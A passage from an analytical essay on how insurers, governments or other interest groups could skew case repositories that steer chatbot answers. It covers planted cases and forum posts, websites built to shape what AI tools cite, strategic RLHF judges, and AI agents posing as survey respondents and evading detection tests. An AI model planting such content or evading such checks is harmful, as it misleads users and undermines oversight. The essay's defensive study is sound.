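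The same article describes a smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, where there is better evidence that residents' names were misused. The regional air district was considering a rule to phase out gas water heaters. At least 85 letters against it came from a software company that uses AI, paid for by the Bay Area Council, a business group. Ten residents said they had not sent emails that carried their names. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, found that Chevron had given the council about $150,000 during the quarter in which it campaigned against the rule. Neither organization explained what the money was for. District staff recommended a one-year delay and the council claimed victory, but it is not known how much the letters contributed.

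A campaign can look large without sending many messages. Until September 2026, the main federal comment website let anyone who attached a file state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and added that number to the public total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) report testing this on one proposal and seeing the count rise from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a plan to change federal grant rules when the true number was about 164,000. It is unclear whether anyone inflated that total deliberately.

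The government has since removed the question from the form. A repository that gave extra weight to submissions made on behalf of many people would invite the same trick. The insurer could submit one case and claim to speak for 10,000 satisfied customers.

### Promoting cases where chatbots and researchers look

The company can also influence the sources of cases. The Washington team took many of its seed cases from a Reddit forum, and a repository for financial questions might draw on a similar one. The company would need several accounts to post favorable stories there and upvote them enough for researchers to notice the stories.

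One successful post could produce many cases. Legal experts named five key dimensions for the mobile game described earlier, so three variations on each would add 15 cases to the single seed case. The company would have influenced which situations the experts and crowd workers considered, but it would not control the verdicts, because they would still do their jobs.

This tactic leaves evidence on the forum, in the accounts' histories and the timing of their votes, but that evidence may not carry over into the repository. Feng and colleagues slightly edited some forum posts to protect people's anonymity, which is good practice but can also remove clues about who wrote them.

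A later version of the procedure might let the company bypass the forum. Feng and colleagues plan to add a new request to the collection whenever the collection has no closely related case. The company's employees could then ask the chatbot about the annuity in situations that no stored case covers, and their requests would become cases.

There is no known example of anyone promoting forum posts to get them into a repository. The closest parallel is an effort to publish web pages for chatbots to find. In 2025 the Israeli government hired Clock Tower X, a company run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale. Responsible Statecraft reported that the $6 million contract included websites meant to "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The contract also required at least 100 original pieces of content and 5,000 variants every month, according to Greatreporter's *What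 Exactly Is Israel Doing to Influence AI Bot Responses* (2026). By July 2026 its total value was $46.5 million, according to a Drop Site News investigation cited in Gökmen's *Israel funded $46.5M campaign to influence AI responses on Gaza war* (2026).

The motive and the attempt are both unusually clear in this case. Parscale confirmed that he was using websites to influence chatbots, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*. He also said his company had disclosed the work in its public filings as an agent of a foreign government.

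The evidence of an effect is weaker. The ten websites had few human readers, but Common Crawl, a web archive many AI developers use for training, captured them 912 times in the first half of 2026. That figure comes from The Siasat Daily's *Israel is paying millions to influence what AI tells you about Gaza*, which also relies on Drop Site. In Drop Site's tests, the AI search tool Perplexity endorsed closer military ties between the United States and Israel and cited one of the websites as its top source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited websites from the network.

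These tests show that the pages reached some answers, but not that the answers would have been different without them. Claude and ChatGPT did not appear to have learned from the websites in training, though both could still find the sites through a web search. Public support for Israel in the United States also continued to fall, though it might have fallen further without the campaign.

A second effort took the form of a think tank. The Israel-backed Hanover Institute published 124 reports in nine days, according to Wullman's *124 reports in nine days* (2026). Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026) describes a $100,000 campaign of anonymous articles framed as questions someone might ask a chatbot. A page that resembles the user's question is more likely to turn up in a search, just as a planted case works best when it closely resembles the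 request.

Each of Parscale's websites states that it is distributed on behalf of Israel, as American law requires, but chatbots that cite the websites usually leave this out. A repository that stored only the text of each case could lose the origins of forum posts just as easily.

### What organized groups can add

A repository that refused all organized submissions would also have gaps. The 300 customers who paid the annuity's charge may never write about it on the forum that supplies the seed cases. A consumer group that handles their complaints could provide the cases that the company withholds.

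Public comments suggest that outsiders often know things officials don't. Spangher and colleagues estimate that about 30 percent of commenters bring specialized knowledge. They also matched comments to the parts of rules that agencies later changed or added, and found that agencies took up wording from about 11 percent of the matched comments on changed provisions and 26 percent of those on new ones. A language model made these classifications, and similar wording doesn't prove that a comment caused the change, but the figures suggest that public comments aren't mostly noise.

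Organized groups may be especially useful where language models write many of the cases. In the same study, the models' points overlapped with as much as 68 percent of the government's claims but as little as 26 percent of labor unions' claims. Commenting on a regulation is a different task from writing variations on a case, but if models omit the same things in both, a repository that depended on them would probably lack situations that a union could easily describe.

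Excluding short or repetitive submissions would also remove useful cases. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of how commenters bring evidence to regulators, left out comments shorter than two pages because earlier research had found little substance in them. The excluded comments included 2,024 form comments, half of which were no longer than 113 words. That cutoff is sensible for technical evidence, but a useful case can be much shorter than two pages. The mobile game seed case is only about 60 words long, and a customer could describe an unexpected charge in fewer.

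Even identical complaints contain some information. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that agencies count form letters as a sign of public interest without treating each one as independent technical evidence. If 500 customers send the same paragraph about the annuity's charge, the operator learns that the problem is worth covering, although one or two cases may be enough.

Customers would also need some organization just to restore the original answer. After the company has added its five cases, the retrieval window contains those five and four older ones that oppose a recommendation. Suppose one customer adds a case about the charge that is closer to the request than any of the company's. It pushes out the most distant case in the window, which is one of the four older cases, so the vote remains 5 to 4 for the company. The same happens with the next three customers,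 and the answer changes only when a fifth customer's case pushes out one of the company's.

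## Steering a repository through its judges, experts and funders

The insurance company could influence the repository without submitting any cases. It could get its own people hired as judges, arrange for a friendly consultant to join an expert workshop, or help pay for the whole project. Mathematical results and audits of online surveys give some idea of what dishonest judges could achieve. For experts and funders, the evidence comes mostly from how existing projects work.

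### Judges who exaggerate

Most research on dishonest judges concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask what happens if some of these people use their choices to steer the model instead of reporting what they like. A method is strategyproof if no participant gains by misreporting a judgment, whatever the others report.

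Their simplest example has two judges and two responses. In the annuity case, suppose response A recommends the product mildly and partly explains the withdrawal charge, scoring 0.5 for recommendation and 0.5 for explanation. Response B recommends it more strongly but omits the charge, scoring 0.75 and 0. One judge works for the insurer and cares only about the recommendation, while the other cares only about the explanation. Response A is worth 0.5 to each judge, or 1 in total. Response B is worth 0.75 to the insurer's judge and nothing to the other, or 0.75 in total, so a method that maximizes the total picks A.

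The insurer's judge can change this by pretending to dislike explanations as much as he likes recommendations. Response A's two scores then cancel, so it appears to be worth nothing to him and its apparent total falls to 0.5. The method picks B, and he gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. The developer infers the strength of his tastes from his comparisons, so he only has to choose as someone with the pretended tastes would.

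A single judge can do more damage in a large group. Suppose 100 of 101 judges want the charge explained, but each cares only one-hundredth as strongly as the method allows. The remaining judge wants something that response B contains only a trace of, but he claims to care as strongly as the method allows about bullet points, which B is full of and nobody values. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, a claim like this slightly outweighs all the other judges combined. The model learns to give response B, and nearly all the benefit of the better response is lost. The example depends on the honest judges caring so little. If each cared a tenth as strongly as the method allows, they would outweigh the lone judge by about ten to one.

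### The price of a strategyproof method

One remedy is to require a strategyproof method, but with k judges, there are situations in which any such method gives them at most 1/k of the total benefit they would get from the best possible model.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections. According to the theorem, if at least three candidates can win and chance plays no part, the only strategyproof voting rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favorite always wins. Kleine Buening and colleagues show how to rewrite any election as a small training problem, with voters as judges and candidates as possible responses. A strategyproof training method would therefore give a strategyproof voting rule, so the method must either follow one judge or choose only between two fixed responses.

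Suppose the method always picks the favorite of one of ten judges, the dictator. He values response A at 1 and response B at almost 1, while the other nine value B at 1 and A at almost nothing. B is worth nearly 10 in total, but the method picks A, which is worth about 1. A method that chooses between two fixed responses fails when everybody wants a third. Picking the dictator at random also fails if each judge has a different favorite and they all share a second choice. That second choice may be worth nearly 10 in total, but no dictator would pick it.

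Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this by adding assumptions. Their method estimates how much each judge values each feature of a response, then takes the median (the middle value) for each feature separately. A judge who already wants more explanation than the median can't raise the median by demanding even more. Because comparisons give only a rough estimate of each judge's values, the method considers a range of plausible medians and chooses the model whose worst result across that range is best.

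If the method used each judge's exact reported values, nobody would gain by lying. Because it uses estimates, a judge may gain a little, but the limit on that gain halves when each judge makes four times as many comparisons. The total benefit approaches the best possible as the numbers of judges and comparisons grow, but the comparisons have to grow faster. When the number of judges doubles, each must make about four times as many comparisons to keep one part of the error from rising.

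The method makes demanding assumptions about the judges: each judge's values must be a weighted sum of known features, and each judge must have compared a wide enough variety of responses. The developer must also be able to adjust each feature without affecting the others. A chatbot that keeps its answers short may not meet this condition, because a fuller explanation of the charge leaves less room for anything else. The method also assumes that the judges represent the people the model should serve, which would be false if an interest group packed the panel.

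### Rating cases instead of comparing responses

Crowd workers in the University of Washington procedure rate each response from 1 to 5, so they can state how strongly they feel instead of revealing it through many comparisons. If the operator averages the ratings, a worker can easily sway the result by exaggerating. Suppose a response needs an average of 3 to count as appropriate, and four workers rate it 2, 2, 2 and 4. A fifth thinks it deserves a 4, which would make the average 2.8. She reports a 5 instead, which raises the average to 3, and the response passes. Using the median would have prevented this, since it is 2 whether she reports a 4 or a 5.

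Judges may also give several ratings at once, as the Washington workers do. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) proves that, with three or more judges, taking the median rating on each scale has the best worst-case guarantee of any strategyproof method that treats all judges alike. The theorem allows any number as a rating, so it fits a five-point scale only roughly.

The median has a drawback even when everyone is honest. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) points out that the median can't give full weight to the most accurate worker, so its average error doesn't disappear as more judgments arrive. If only one of the five judges understood annuities, the median would often fail to reflect her judgment.

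Medians also stop providing protection if the operator uses them to choose among several responses. Suppose three judges honestly rate broad advice and a detailed answer as follows.

| | Broad advice | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| First judge | 4 | 5 |
| Second judge | 5 | 3 |
| Third judge | 2 | 3 |
| Median | 4 | 3 |

Broad advice wins at first, but the first judge prefers the detailed answer, so she lowers her rating for broad advice to 1. The median rating for broad advice falls to 2, and the detailed answer wins with a median of 3. Feng and colleagues had not settled on a formula for turning ratings into verdicts, so it is unclear how vulnerable their procedure would be to this tactic.

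*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of research on learning from people's preferences, argues that judges become strategic once they understand how a system combines their answers. It cites a study that found ordinary RLHF works like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points based on its place in each voter's ranking. Under that rule, a voter can help a favorite by ranking its strongest rival last.

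*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more encouraging conclusion. It also assumes that people's values are weighted sums of known features, but it treats each request as a choice between two responses, which makes a majority vote on each request strategyproof. A voter who votes for the response she likes less can only help it win, and she can't exaggerate her preference because her vote counts once.

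Ordinary RLHF comes close to a random version of this vote when judges choose consistently, because the model gives each response about as often as the judges pick it. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed manipulation only for newer methods, which learn from people's differing preferences without simply pooling their answers. Their warning about existing methods is therefore narrower than it sounds, although exaggeration can still be possible when judges choose less consistently.

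Letting a randomly chosen judge decide each request is also strategyproof, but a small group with strong views can then lose badly to a large majority that barely cares, and in theory this loss has no limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues examined real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, and found that the method lost only a limited part of the best attainable total. However, none of the four datasets had an intense minority opposing an indifferent majority, as a repository that covers a rare disease might.

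### What these methods can't prevent

If a repository asks judges to choose between two verdicts and adopts the majority's choice, no judge can gain by lying alone, but groups can still gain by trading votes. Suppose an insurer's judge, a landlord's judge and an independent judge decide two cases. The insurer's judge cares a lot about an annuity case and slightly about an eviction case, and the landlord's judge has the opposite priorities. Each honestly opposes the verdict the other wants, and the independent judge opposes both, so both verdicts fail by 2 votes to 1. If the insurer's and landlord's judges agree to support each other, both verdicts pass by 2 to 1.

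Strategyproof methods don't prevent an interest group from packing a panel with honest judges who share its views. If three of five judges sell annuities and sincerely believe that most people should own one, they control both the majority and the median without misreporting anything. An interest group may therefore gain more from choosing who sits on the panel than from getting judges to misreport their views.

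Precedent gives judges another reason to misreport their views. A judge may think the chatbot should recommend the annuity to the widow from the last section, but vote against it because approval might lead the chatbot to recommend the annuity to people in different circumstances. The model in which majority voting is strategyproof leaves out this motive, because in that model a vote on one request affects only that request.

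### AI agents as judges

An interest group might be able to use AI agents as judges instead of recruiting people. In 2025 the Dartmouth political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answers online surveys while posing as a person, with a consistent background and a memory of its earlier answers. According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), as few as 10 to 52 fake responses, at five cents each, would have flipped the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 election. So few responses could matter only because the polls were close. A repository case may have only a handful of judges, so three agents could decide a case with five judges.

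Researchers disagree about how many such agents are already taking surveys. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents, on 211 people who took the survey in person, and on respondents from seven platforms. They kept the five tests that agents often failed but people rarely did. One checks for unnatural typing, and another hides an instruction in text that only software can read.

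Among the people tested in person, 2.4 percent failed at least one of the five tests. On the platforms, the share ranged from 6 percent at Prolific to 41 percent at Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which has since stopped accepting new customers. Some of these failures may have come from people who pasted text or looked up answers.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study with lower estimates. The study flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16 percent of 400 responses from MTurk. Prolific paid for the study, and Westwood objected that outsiders could not check the company's detection tool. Its participants also had high approval ratings, so they may be more reliable than average. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), who include a Prolific employee and a former adviser to the company,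 also argue that warnings like Westwood's overstate the problem. Both sets of estimates suggest that the risk depends heavily on where an operator recruits its judges.

*From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) points out that most people who send an agent to take a survey want to earn a few dollars. They don't care about the results, so this is not capture, but it can still change the moral judgments a survey records. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. MTurk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 for people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

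An interest group would also judge the cost of an AI agent differently from someone who wants the payment. Outside experts who knew nothing about the tests built six agents to evade them, and the tests caught all six. An expert with full knowledge of the survey built an agent that evaded every test it faced, but it took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn $1, so nobody would use it to make money. An insurer that wanted a particular verdict might still find it cheap, since three such judges would cost less than $20. The insurer would first have to learn which tests the operator used, so Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing them.

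### Experts who choose the relevant facts

Experts can influence a repository before anyone gives a verdict, because they decide which facts are important. In the Washington workshops, the experts took turns presenting the key dimensions behind their choices, and the others commented. The 20 experts produced 28 dimensions, and a project poster by Feng and colleagues credits some of them to individuals. For the mobile game, a law school dean asked whether the users included minors, and a law student asked what type of data the company collected and sold.

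A single dimension could add as many as 99 cases to the repository if GPT-4 wrote three variations of each of the 33 seed cases along it. The real number would usually be smaller because most dimensions don't apply to every case. The age of a game's players, for example, has no bearing on a dispute about eviction.

Suppose a consultant who works for annuity companies joins a workshop of three. She makes the reasonable suggestion that a chatbot should consider how much the customer fears losing money in the stock market, and the other two agree. The language model then writes versions of the 62-year-old's question in which the customer is unworried, somewhat worried, or too worried to sleep. Judges may well favor recommending an annuity in the last version. If nobody mentions when the customer will need her savings, the model writes no versions that vary the timing, and nothing in the repository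 shows that timing matters.

Keeping a fact out of a case is harder than adding one, because an extra dimension only has to sound relevant. If one expert leaves a fact out, another may raise it, in the same workshop or in a different one that discusses the same case, and crowd workers can add it when they repair the case.

This risk comes from the procedure itself. There is no evidence that any of the Washington experts tried to favor a client. Feng and colleagues chose them for their degrees, licenses and professional practice, which indicate knowledge but not independence. Avoiding everyone with a stake would be hard. If one in ten eligible experts had a tie to an affected industry, a random group of 20 would include at least one of them 88 percent of the time. Experts with such ties may also know the industry's products best.

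Newer projects still use small groups. *PolicyPad* (2025) describes a tool that lets experts draft policies for language models together. Its developers recruited 22 legal and mental health experts, partly through personal connections and snowball sampling, in which participants help find other participants. The experts worked in groups of two to four, because the researchers had found that about three people could collaborate well while each still had room to contribute. Groups this small could also make it easier for an expert with a stake in the outcome to steer the discussion, and snowball sampling could let such an expert bring in like-minded colleagues, though there is no evidence that either happened.

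### Funders and the choice of questions

The Washington project's funding came from Democratic Inputs to AI, a program that OpenAI's nonprofit announced in May 2023. The program offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public help decide what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) gave applicants a list of policy questions, including when an assistant should provide medical, financial or legal advice, and teams could also write their own. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose the winners, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

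The project depended on OpenAI's models as well as its money. The team modeled the five kinds of response on styles it had seen in those models, and GPT-4 wrote the variations. If the models seldom offered to draft a letter for the user, for example, that response would probably be missing from the options judges could choose. These were practical choices for a study of chatbots in 2023. Feng and colleagues disclose the grant and thank OpenAI staff for discussions, and the program required teams to publish their findings and code. Nothing suggests that OpenAI tried to influence particular verdicts.

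A funder can still affect which repositories exist. OpenAI limited the program to questions about how models behave, partly because it could test changes to that behavior, and acknowledged that this left out subjects such as AI's economic impact. An insurers' association could fund a repository on how to explain annuities but exclude the question of whether a chatbot should compare them with cheaper products. Every expert and judge could then work honestly without ever considering the question most awkward for the association.

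### How an operator can change the answer

The operator runs the repository from day to day and can change its answers without adding a case or altering a verdict. In the earlier example, the insurer's five cases win by 5 votes to 4 in a retrieval window of nine. Widening the window to fifteen adds the next six closest cases, and if all six oppose a recommendation, the insurer loses by 10 votes to 5. An operator who prefers the insurer's answer could keep the window at nine and say, perhaps truthfully, that a smaller window saves money.

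Operators also decide when to stop asking for judgments. If the public is evenly split on a case, any one panel will favor the operator's preferred verdict about half the time. An operator who could discard up to two unfavorable panels and convene another would get that verdict about seven times out of eight. Shifts in public opinion would give the operator more chances to get the verdict it wants. OpenAI reported that many of its grant teams found public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next.

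Where judges are recruited can also affect their verdicts. Some of the grant teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimistic people were more supportive of how AI models behave. A developer that recruited online for convenience would introduce this bias by accident, but one that did so to get favorable verdicts could be capturing its own repository.

Wojtowicz and colleagues similarly write that choices about how much weight a system gives each participant "concentrate power in whoever sets them". But they add that developers already make such choices in ordinary RLHF when they decide who compares the responses.

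### How much control should the developer have?

There are good reasons to leave much of this control with the company that builds the AI system. It can remove planted cases quickly, and it is an obvious party to hold responsible when the system gives harmful advice. A repository that nobody firmly controls may be easier for organized outsiders to take over. If every verdict followed the latest vote, daily changes in public opinion would also make the system's answers erratic.

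A developer can sometimes protect people whom a majority would ignore. In every session run by one of OpenAI's grant teams, a small group thought it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, and strongly disliked the results of majority votes. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a system can guarantee that no participant loses more than a set amount, though the average outcome is somewhat worse. Somebody has to set that limit, and a majority may have little reason to do so.

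However, the developer has its own interests. It may prefer verdicts that please customers, reduce its legal risk or save money, and it can get them without recruiting any judges. Refusing every question about annuities might spare it complaints but leave the 62-year-old without help. Consulting the public may then make the developer's decisions look more legitimate without changing them. OpenAI listed a form of this problem, "participation washing", among the dangers it wanted applicants to address. It also wrote that "No single individual, company, or even country should dictate these decisions."

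Most arguments for developer control concern maintenance, such as removing bad cases and keeping answers consistent. They are weaker reasons to let the developer also choose the topics, experts and judges. A developer could keep the power to delete a planted case within the hour and give those other choices to a body it doesn't employ or fund. OpenAI's program shared only some of this control. Outside experts helped select the teams, and in 2024 OpenAI announced a team to build public input into its models. But it had described the initial experiments as not binding, so it remained free to decide which results to use.

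## Vetting submissions

An operator can check submissions before they reach the judges, but no single check would stop the insurance company. Its five annuity cases could come from five real customers and contain nothing false. The operator has to ask four separate questions about each submission:

- Is the submitter a distinct person?
- Did the case happen, or does the submitter say that it is hypothetical?
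- Does the submitter have an interest in the verdict that they haven't declared?
- Does the description omit facts that the other side would raise?

No known repository uses all four questions, and nobody has tested a procedure that includes them all. American courts have long dealt with hidden interests and one-sided facts, so their rules are a useful place to start.

### Why courts require opponents

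Article III of the US Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court has generally taken this to mean that the two sides must want different outcomes. The legal reference page *Adverse Litigants*, from Justia, describes an early example, *Lord v. Veazie* (1850). Veazie had given Lord a deed guaranteeing certain rights that a third person also claimed. The two men then staged a lawsuit over the deed, on facts they had agreed on. Both wanted the same ruling, and the person who would lose from it was not in court. The justices called their conduct "highly reprehensible". In 1892 the Court gave another reason for the rule: a group defeated in a legislature should not be able to attack the new law through a friendly lawsuit.

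The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Johnson* (1943) shows how a court can uncover a lawsuit arranged by the defendant. During the Second World War, a tenant named Roach sued his landlord for charging more than federal rent control allowed. The landlord argued that the rent law was unconstitutional, and the trial court agreed. Roach then swore in a written statement that he had sued at the landlord's request and under a false name. He had never met or paid his lawyer, had not read the complaint, and didn't know who had paid the $15 filing fee. He learned from a newspaper how much money he was demanding. The landlord did not deny any of this, and the Supreme Court ordered the trial court to dismiss the lawsuit, without deciding whether the rent law was constitutional.

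A repository that checked only facts would have admitted Roach's case, since the government did not claim that the two men had invented any facts about the rent. The government had also joined the lawsuit to defend the law, so the trial court had heard from at least one genuine opponent. The Supreme Court still set the ruling aside because the landlord had controlled both sides of the original dispute.

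The rule against collusive suits does little to stop a patient interest group. *Collusive Suit*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that people may sue purely to test a law, as long as the two sides want different outcomes. Justia describes a lawsuit over Native American land that Congress had authorized as a test, in which the same tribal funds paid the lawyers on both sides. The Supreme Court dismissed it in 1911, but the claimants got their ruling a year later by suing the Secretary of the Interior instead. In 1936 the Court even decided a case in which the president of a coal company had sued his own company, where his father was a vice president.

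Siegel (2024) argues in *The Article III Mask v. The Article III Reality* that the Article III requirement is mostly a series of formalities. An interest group can look for someone with a suitable injury, and a plaintiff may incur an injury on purpose. Some proceedings, such as applications for citizenship, have no opposing party. Scholars debate how far Article III requires one, according to a review on the website Jotwell.

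### Confirming that the submitter is a distinct person

When a case arrives, the operator can send a message to the submitter's address and hold the case until someone replies. If the same person has sent several cases, the operator keeps them but records that they have one source. If nobody replies within two weeks, the operator rejects the case but lets the person try again. By contrast, the Southern California air regulator could conclude little when most of the senders it contacted didn't answer.

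Email addresses cost almost nothing, so a group could still confirm hundreds of false names. A personhood credential is harder to fake. This digital token shows that its holder is a real person who has not enrolled before, without revealing their name. *BioBind* (2026), a proposal for credentials based on body scans, draws on earlier work that separates two properties. Uniqueness means that one person can't obtain two credentials, and unlinkability means that nobody can connect a person's activity in different places.

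World ID, a system already in use, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb and privately checks whether the same person has enrolled before. Someone who has enrolled could still lend or sell their credential. A face check at each use makes this harder but creates another privacy risk. One World ID method runs the check on the user's phone. *BioBind* also describes a design, still unfinished in late October 2026, in which a closed face-matching program runs in an isolated part of a cloud server. The program receives the raw images and signs the result. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the data behind it, then links the result to the person's credential. A repository using this design wouldn't need to see anyone's face, but submitters would have to trust the cloud program with their face images.

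*BioBind* mentions an alternative, CanDID, which relies on a committee and on accounts people already have. CanDID could spare people a scan, but it might exclude those with few accounts.

Case repositories have a further privacy problem because the cases are often personal. To count each person's submissions, an operator needs a code for each person that stays the same across cases. That code would also link a woman's eviction case to her medical case, so a recognizable detail in either could identify her in both. Using a different code for each topic would protect her better, but the operator could no longer see that one person was submitting cases on many topics.

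Credentials would hardly slow down the insurer, which needs only five real people and has a thousand customers. They would be more useful against one person posing as thousands or against fake judges, although a judge with a valid credential could still let an AI agent do the work. For most submissions, a confirmation message is probably enough. If an operator requires credentials, it should offer another way to submit for people who refuse a scan. A legal aid clinic, for example, could vouch for a client without naming her.

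### Separating real cases from hypothetical ones

The record in *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023), a well-known U.S. Supreme Court case, contains a doubtful fact. Lorie Smith, a web designer in Colorado, wanted to start making wedding websites, but not for same-sex couples. In September 2016 she asked a federal court to stop the state from enforcing its anti-discrimination law against her. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal group, represented her.

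The day after Smith sued, her website received an inquiry from a "Stewart", who said he was marrying someone called Mike and wanted design work for their invitations. He added that they "might also stretch to a website". Her lawyers cited the inquiry in February 2017 as proof that a same-sex couple had asked for her services.

Stewart's phone number was in the court file, but he said nobody called him about the inquiry until a reporter did in 2023. The New Republic's *The Mysterious Case of the Fake Gay Marriage Website* appeared the day before the Supreme Court ruled. Stewart told the magazine that the contact details were his, but that he had never sent the inquiry and was married to a woman at the time. Alliance Defending Freedom denies inventing the inquiry, and nobody has established who sent it.

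The inquiry does not appear to have affected the ruling. Smith had to show standing, a real enough stake in the dispute to be allowed to sue. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2017), the trial court called the inquiry "too imprecise", partly because Stewart and Mike might not both be men. The court let her challenge only the ban on announcing her policy, not the ban on turning customers away.

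The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit (2021) decided that Smith could challenge both, for reasons unrelated to Stewart. Colorado had already acted against a baker who refused to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, any customer Smith turned away could file a complaint, and the state would not rule out acting against her. Smith lost in that court on other grounds. The Supreme Court accepted the Tenth Circuit's reasoning on standing, which neither side disputed by then, and ruled for her 6–3.

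In *Does the Discourse on 303 Creative Portend a Standing Realignment?*, Re (2023) finds that neither of the higher courts explicitly mentioned the inquiry. A Supreme Court lawyer had suggested that Colorado might have stopped contesting Smith's standing because it believed a couple had contacted her, but Re replies that the state did contest standing when it urged the Court not to take the case. The lawyer himself doubted that the inquiry had changed the result.

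Colorado's attorney general had a different objection, calling the lawsuit a "made up case" because Smith wasn't yet offering wedding websites when she sued (Connecticut Public, 2023). But courts have long allowed people to challenge a law before breaking it if they face a credible threat of punishment. Smith was open that her wedding business was only a plan, while whoever sent the inquiry presented an invented customer as real.

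A repository can make the same distinction by asking submitters whether a case happened to them, happened to someone else or is hypothetical. A hypothetical case keeps that label and needs no evidence. For a case reported as real, staff contact someone involved or ask for a document with the names blacked out. If they can't confirm the events, they relabel the case as hypothetical. They reject it only if they find that the submitter presented invented events as real, which a short call to Stewart might have revealed.

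Readers could work out from the courts' written opinions whether the inquiry mattered. A repository that stores only verdicts has no record of the judges' reasoning, so if a case turns out to contain a false detail, the operator has to remove the detail and ask new judges.

### Asking about interests

An operator could model its questions about a submitter's interests on Roach's sworn statement. It could ask who suggested the submission, who wrote it, whether anyone paid for it, and whether the submitter has read it. It could also ask whether the submitter or their employer would gain from a particular verdict. A company should have to say how many similar cases it could have submitted and how it chose among them.

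Declaring an interest should not disqualify anyone, since a tenant facing eviction has an interest too. The operator records the interest for publication with the case, and the submission continues to the next check. If the submitter doesn't answer the question about interests, the operator rejects the case. If staff later find that an answer was false, they withdraw the case and review everything else from the same source.

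Dishonest submitters can lie on the form. The scheme in *Johnson* came to light because the government had a reason to investigate: it wanted to save its rent law. Nobody may have a similar reason to investigate a case about annuities. Random audits would help. If the operator interviewed one submitter in five, it would have about a two-thirds chance of reaching at least one of the insurer's five customers. The interview would still fail to expose the scheme if that customer had a good cover story or didn't know that the company had chosen her.

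### Letting the other side respond

A case that passes these checks can still be one-sided. Before the judges see it, the operator can publish the description for three weeks, without the submitter's name or preferred verdict, and notify groups that the verdict might affect. These groups may point out a missing fact or submit a contrasting case that differs in one respect. The submitter then has a week to reply. Staff add a fact to a real case only if they can confirm it. If the case is hypothetical, they write a second version with the new fact. The judges see the completed description and any contrasting case together.

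Suppose a consumer group asks when each customer in the insurer's five cases needed the money. All five had left it untouched for ten years, so staff add this to the descriptions. The judges may still approve a recommendation for those customers. But the 62-year-old has not mentioned when she will need her savings, so a careful sorting step can now detect that the five cases may not apply to her. If it rejects them, the chatbot relies on the four older cases in the window and recommends nothing.

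If the consumer group submitted five contrasting cases instead, the result would be less certain. Suppose all ten new cases are closer to her request than any of the older ones. The window holds only nine, so the case furthest from her request is left out. If that case is one of the consumer group's, the company still wins by 5 votes to 4. Completing the company's descriptions is therefore more reliable than submitting new cases, at least in a system that sorts what it retrieves. Without a sorting step, the added fact helps only if it makes a case less similar to her request.

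Sometimes nobody will respond. In *United States v. Windsor* (2013), the government declined to defend a federal law that excluded same-sex spouses, so a group from the House of Representatives defended it instead. Justia lists the group's participation among the Court's reasons for deciding the case. The Court can also appoint an outsider, as it did in *Jones v. Hendrix* (2023), when it chose a lawyer to make an argument that neither side was making and then ruled for that lawyer's side. Siegel thinks such appointments undermine the Court's frequent claim that only people with a stake in a dispute will argue it properly. An operator could similarly pay someone to look for omissions when no affected group comes forward.

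This stage gives interest groups another chance to influence the repository. A rival insurer could delay every annuity case with trivial questions, or use contrasting cases to promote its own product. The operator should limit each group to one response per submission and put contrasting cases through the same checks as any other case.

### Objections to vetting

Vetting can favor organizations with money and staff. An insurer can assign an employee to answer the operator's questions, while a customer who lost money may give up partway through the forms. The customer also has more privacy to lose, because the case is about her own life. The operator can reduce these disadvantages by doing the checking itself, accepting hypothetical cases without documents, and saving longer interviews for people who submit often. These measures should keep the system open to individuals.

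Letting everyone respond is not enough to make the response stage fair. An insurer will read every notice about annuities, but most of its customers won't read any. The operator also has to pay someone to represent people who are unlikely to take part, and that person must be independent of both the operator and the companies involved.

Another objection is that vetting gives the vetters power over the verdicts. The history of standing, the rules on who may sue, gives some support to this worry. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the justices had to decide whether anyone could sue over a plan to forgive student debt and whether the plan was legal. Siegel sees no logical connection between the two questions, but each of the nine justices favored the same side on both. Re adds that justices who are out of power have often tried to tighten standing rules. A vetter who dislikes annuities could likewise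 find fault with the insurer's paperwork.

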